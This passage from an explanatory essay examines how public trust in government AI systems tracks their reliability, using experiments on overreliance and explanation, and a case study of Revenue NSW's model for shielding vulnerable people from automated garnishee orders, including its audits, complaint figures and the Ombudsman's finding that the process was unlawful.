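One way to make people stop and think is to have them decide before they see the advice, so that they can compare it with their own answer. This often reduces overreliance, but in the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, it left people slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. It is also impractical when the AI tool chooses which files an official opens.

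A second opinion helps most when its source makes different mistakes. Suppose two tools each answer yes or no and are each wrong on 20 percent of claims, independently of each other. They will agree on 68 percent of claims, and 94 percent of those shared answers will be right. The official can then focus on the other 32 percent, where the tools disagree. If the second tool is built on the same model and makes the same mistakes, the two will always agree and still be wrong 20 percent of the time.

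### Disclosing a model's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested whether warning people about an AI system's weaknesses makes their trust more accurate. In October 2025, 418 people in the UK each looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the prediction.

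The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. The first had no examples, the second had two confident predictions, the third had two unconfident predictions, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, and showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's answer. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

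Seeing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference. People who saw the demonstration of weaknesses differed mainly from those who had seen no examples, so the demonstration may have added little. The researchers also measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks of the AI's performance. The two groups differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The researchers call the effect reliable in the paper's abstract, but in the discussion they more accurately call the differences "inconsistent".

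The particular 15 cases a participant saw mattered more than the introduction. The cases explained about 6 percent of the variation in trust and about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between trust and the benchmarks. The second figure exaggerates how much people noticed, because the gap can change even when trust doesn't. Someone who gives every prediction a 70 will be 10 points off if the AI is right on 9 of her 15 cases, but only about 3 points off if it is right on 11.

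Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. This is not very surprising, because nobody told participants whether the AI had been right, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues showed theirs the correct answers.

### Help that depends on current trust

People may need different help depending on whether they trust an AI system too little or too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant, learned the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

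The researchers then had the assistant change its behaviour when trust was below 5 or above 8. The results below are for problems on which the person and the assistant initially disagreed.

| Help | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the AI's answer may be right | Low trust | Rejection of right advice fell by 13–31%, and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Reasons the AI's answer may be wrong | High trust | Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
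| A message that the AI is thinking, for 10 seconds | Low trust | No improvement |
| A 10-second wait before the final decision | High trust | Less acceptance of wrong advice and better accuracy |

Giving the same explanations on every problem worked less well, and doctors who always saw supporting reasons became less accurate.

These gains came partly because people got better at telling right advice from wrong, and partly because they changed how much advice they followed. If people had only followed more or less advice at random, a fall in one error rate would have come with an equal rise in the other. Srinivasan and Thomason found instead that the sum of the two rates fell when the assistant gave explanations at the right moments.

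Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. Supporting explanations also came with a compulsory 15-second wait, which may account for some of their effect. The assistant responded to the level of trust regardless of whether it was justified, so a similar tool would show a doubtful official more supporting explanations even when the doubts are correct. An agency would also need to know how much each official trusts the tool at a given moment, which Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer accurately from people's behaviour.

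### Does information about performance change trust?

A claimant never sees the advice, so none of these remedies apply to her, but she could be told how well the agency performs. Kappler, Verhoest and colleagues (2024), in *What drives trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested whether such information changes trust in a regulator. Their 752 participants were politicians, officials, company representatives and other decision-makers, rather than ordinary citizens, and worked on food safety, data protection or finance in six EU countries.

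Participants read about an invented energy regulator that an independent committee had criticised over its recruitment of qualified staff, irregularities in procurement and the quality of its decisions. A few years later, the committee found either that the regulator had improved or that it hadn't. Participants who read that it had improved gave it an average of 6.32 on an eleven-point trust scale, compared with 5.18 for the others. A randomly chosen participant from the first group had about a 66 percent chance of reporting more trust than one from the second. Trust did not differ significantly between an EU regulator (5.68) and a national one (5.84).

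These people's trust responded to performance, and hardly at all to whose regulator it was. However, Kappler and colleagues expected this of people who deal with regulators in their daily work, and they argue that citizens base their trust more on national identity and general feelings about government. The studies of citizens that they cite link trust to *perceived* performance, which is weaker evidence because someone who already trusts a regulator may rate its performance highly for that reason. A better test would give a representative sample of citizens the real error rates of several regulators and measure whether their trust follows those rates.

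Other experiments on citizens measure approval. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes one in which people viewed policies made with AI more favorably if the government had also consulted citizens. Too much detail about how the AI worked sometimes confused them. Consultation may well be a good idea, but a government could use it to win approval for a bad system as easily as for a good one.

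### An accepted system in New South Wales

Revenue NSW collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales and can take unpaid fines directly from people's bank accounts. It issued 6,905 orders to do so in the year to June 2011 and about 1.5 million in the year to June 2018, by which time software was issuing them automatically. Some people found out at the supermarket till that they had no money. In September 2018 the agency introduced a machine learning model to identify people likely to be vulnerable, so that the software would not issue orders against them.

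Smith, Gillespie and colleagues present the model as a success in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (2026). Regulators and other agencies accepted it, the programme it belonged to won a state award, and the state government called it an example of trustworthy AI. They credit this to six practices, including a purpose that helps people instead of punishing them, openness about faults, and human discretion. But they chose the case because the system was widely accepted, so it can't show that these practices lead to acceptance. They also didn't measure public trust directly, but inferred it from media coverage, interviews with people who represent citizens, and an 87 percent fall in complaints.

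The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), a report by the official who investigates complaints about the state's public bodies, gives the yearly numbers.

| Year to June | Complaints | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 214 | The software began issuing orders automatically |
| 2017 | 118 | The agency began leaving a minimum balance in each account |
| 2018 | 96 | |
| 2019 | 40 | The agency introduced the model |
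| 2020 | 28 | The agency suspended the orders in late March |
| 2021 | 4 | Orders suspended for most of the year |
| 2022 | 6 | Most orders suspended for nearly all of the year |
| 2023 | 18 | Orders resumed until June |

Complaints fell 87 percent, from 214 to 28. More than 60 percent of that drop came before the model existed, probably because the agency had stopped emptying accounts completely. The Ombudsman thinks that change and the model both helped. But complaints only count people who are upset enough to write in, and a model can make many mistakes without changing that number much.

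Smith and colleagues also report that the model is 96 percent accurate and attribute this to continual refinement. According to the NSW Ombudsman, the figure comes from the agency's own 2018 test, which compared the model's choices with what staff would have chosen by hand. The agency had trained the model on about 60,000 people whom staff had already judged eligible for a refund. Vulnerable people who never asked for a refund would be missing from that group, another instance of the selective labels problem.

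Even if staff were always right, 96 percent might not be impressive. The 60,000 were about 1.5 percent of the agency's customers. If the test used a similar mix of people and the 96 percent is overall accuracy, a model that classed nobody as vulnerable would have scored 98.5 percent. Smith and colleagues report that the model often classed people as vulnerable when they weren't, which costs the state money but doesn't harm the person. They also argue that the design kept the model's errors from disadvantaging customers, but a vulnerable person whom the model misses can still lose her money, as she could have before.

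She would get little help from the human check. From March 2019 an official had to approve each batch of orders, which could contain thousands of names. The official looked at a summary with traffic lights, which were almost always green because the software had already applied the same rules. The NSW Ombudsman found that the process for collecting fines had been unlawful until March 2019 and "wrong" for the next three years. His investigation did not cover the model itself, so his report neither confirms nor refutes the accuracy figure.

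The model's accuracy later fell. The state auditor, quoted in Cyber Daily, put it at 83 percent in April 2025, compared with a reported 97 percent in July 2021. If the two tests were comparable, the error rate rose from 3 to 17 percent. Smith and colleagues' 2026 article still gives the accuracy as 96 percent and calls the system widely accepted.

Acceptance was therefore poor evidence of reliability. It may have been better evidence of goodwill, since a model designed to protect people from losing their money has a kinder purpose than one designed to find people to penalise. Smith and colleagues contrast the model with Robodebt, which was less reliable and less trusted. The two systems rank the same way on trust as on reliability, but with only two systems, the rankings would match half the time by chance.

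### Error rates, registers and incident reports

Revenue NSW could have caseworkers assess random samples of the people the model left on the list and the people it removed. The first sample would help the agency estimate how many vulnerable people the model misses. The agency's existing quality checks are not systematic enough for this. The Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* found that the agency's framework gave no guidance on standard sampling, so the cases that managers review may not be representative.

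Publishing the results would help people tell more reliable systems from less reliable ones only if similar agencies published the same measure. A claimant who reads that a model is 83 percent accurate can't tell whether that is good. If publication is voluntary, the agencies with the worst figures will be the least likely to publish.

A register of the AI systems an agency uses tells journalists and auditors which systems they could examine, though it contains no evidence that the systems work. The NSW Ombudsman's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* describes the first attempt to map automated decision-making in the state, which listed 275 systems in use or planned. An incomplete register can mislead, because someone who looks up an agency and finds nothing may wrongly conclude that it uses no AI. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that all ten agencies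 examined in a state audit had a register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed. Gliddon (2026), in *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk*, also reports that agencies did not register all their uses of AI consistently.

Incident reports need to give rates as well as counts. Revenue NSW drew only four complaints in the year to June 2021, but it had suspended the orders for most of that time. Complaints per 100,000 orders would have been a fairer measure. Reporting rules also have to apply to everyone, so that nobody gains by hiding incidents.

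Independent auditors can assess systems that citizens can't, if they have access to the system and a standard to judge it by. The NSW Ombudsman could find the process unlawful because the law set out who had to make the decision. The state auditor could report that the model was 83 percent accurate but could not fail it, because Revenue NSW had never set a target. iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that the auditor told the agency to document what accuracy it expects. An agency may set its own target too low, so it would be better for a regulator or parliament to set it.

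### Trust by proxy

Most people don't need to understand any of this if they can rely on journalists, courts and auditors to raise the alarm when an agency fails. Knowles and Richards argue that the public needs competent institutions more than technical knowledge, and their argument depends on this kind of trust by proxy.

The proxies in New South Wales did eventually work. According to The New Daily (2021), the people who complained about Revenue NSW did not know that a machine was involved, only that their money had gone. The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government special report Annexure A* explains that his staff noticed the rise in complaints and discovered the extent of the automation while looking into them. They then asked a lawyer whether it was legal. The lawyer advised that it was not, because no authorised person had reasoned about whether to issue each order, according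 to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*. After the Ombudsman's 2024 report, Revenue NSW committed to all of his recommendations, according to the NSW Government. A citizen who heard only that the Ombudsman had condemned the process could sensibly have trusted it less, without knowing what machine learning is.

For trust by proxy to follow reliability, someone has to find faults, be free to report them and reach the public. People also have to be able to treat silence as good news, which is hard when many faults never become public. Suppose one agency in five has a seriously faulty system. Auditors find 60 percent of the faults and report 80 percent of what they find, and half of those reports reach the public. The public hears about 24 percent of the faults, so hearing nothing bad about an agency lowers the chance that its system is faulty only from 20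 to 16 percent. If the public heard about 90 percent of faults, silence would lower the chance to about 2 percent.

The chain can break at any of these points. Complaints expose few faults when the people affected blame themselves or have no time to write. In the year to June 2018, Revenue NSW issued about 1.5 million orders, and the Ombudsman counted 96 complaints. An AI developer can break the chain at the reporting stage if it can veto an evaluator's review. The chain can also be too slow. Revenue NSW's software began issuing orders unlawfully in January 2016, but the Ombudsman did not make his formal finding until April 2024.

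Some proxies are less independent than they look. People who are refused hardship assistance by Revenue NSW can appeal to a Hardship Review Board, whose website described it as independent of the agency. The Audit Office of NSW found this description incorrect, partly because one of the board's three members had delegated the role to Revenue NSW. Applicants who trusted the board because they thought it was independent were relying on a false cue, which only another watchdog could correct.

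People can also be wrong about what a proxy has checked. The Ombudsman's earlier investigation looked at how the agency treated people in hardship, and he never tested the model's accuracy. Smith and colleagues nevertheless cite his decision to close that investigation as a sign that the model had earned trust.

### More trust or more watchfulness?

Smith and colleagues advise officials to focus on showing that a system is trustworthy, because the public decides whether to trust it. Many governments instead treat low public trust as an obstacle to remove, because people who distrust an agency may refuse to share data with it or to use services that would help them.

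Maggetti argues that distrust is valuable because sceptical people prompt oversight and keep institutions in check. In his account, trust and distrust can each be warranted or unwarranted, depending on whether the system deserves trust. He argues that regulators should aim for "watchful trust", which combines trust with vigilance. He also cites Laux's proposal for "institutionalized distrust", which starts from the assumption that both people and AI systems will fail and builds checks into the rules of government.

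The two sides agree about systems whose quality is known. Maggetti considers distrust of a reliable system a harmful mistake, and few governments would openly defend trust in a faulty one. They disagree about new systems that nobody has tested properly. A government that has just bought a screening tool would like people to assume it works, but Maggetti's argument gives them a reason not to.

How much doubt is reasonable depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly trusting a tool does four times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, people should accept the tool only when they are more than 80 percent sure that it works. Maggetti applies similar reasoning to whether people or machines should have the final say. He imagines an AI system in charge during a false missile alarm in 1983 and another that could only advise the operators at Chernobyl. He concludes that people should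 be able to overrule a machine when a false alarm would be the worse error, and that a machine may need the power to overrule people when missing a danger would be worse.

Watchfulness also has limits, because nobody has time to monitor every agency, and a person who distrusts all agencies equally gives none of them a reason to improve. Laux's proposal partly solves this by making auditors and courts responsible for distrusting agencies, so that citizens can trust an agency because someone else is checking it.

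Calibration can also require trust to fall. Officials at Revenue NSW told Smith and colleagues that being open about the system's faults lowered trust at first, but that people later came to trust the process more. This is the officials' own recollection, but one would expect trust to drop when people learn about real faults. If a government had judged the project by its trust ratings, the early drop would have given it a reason to stop being open.
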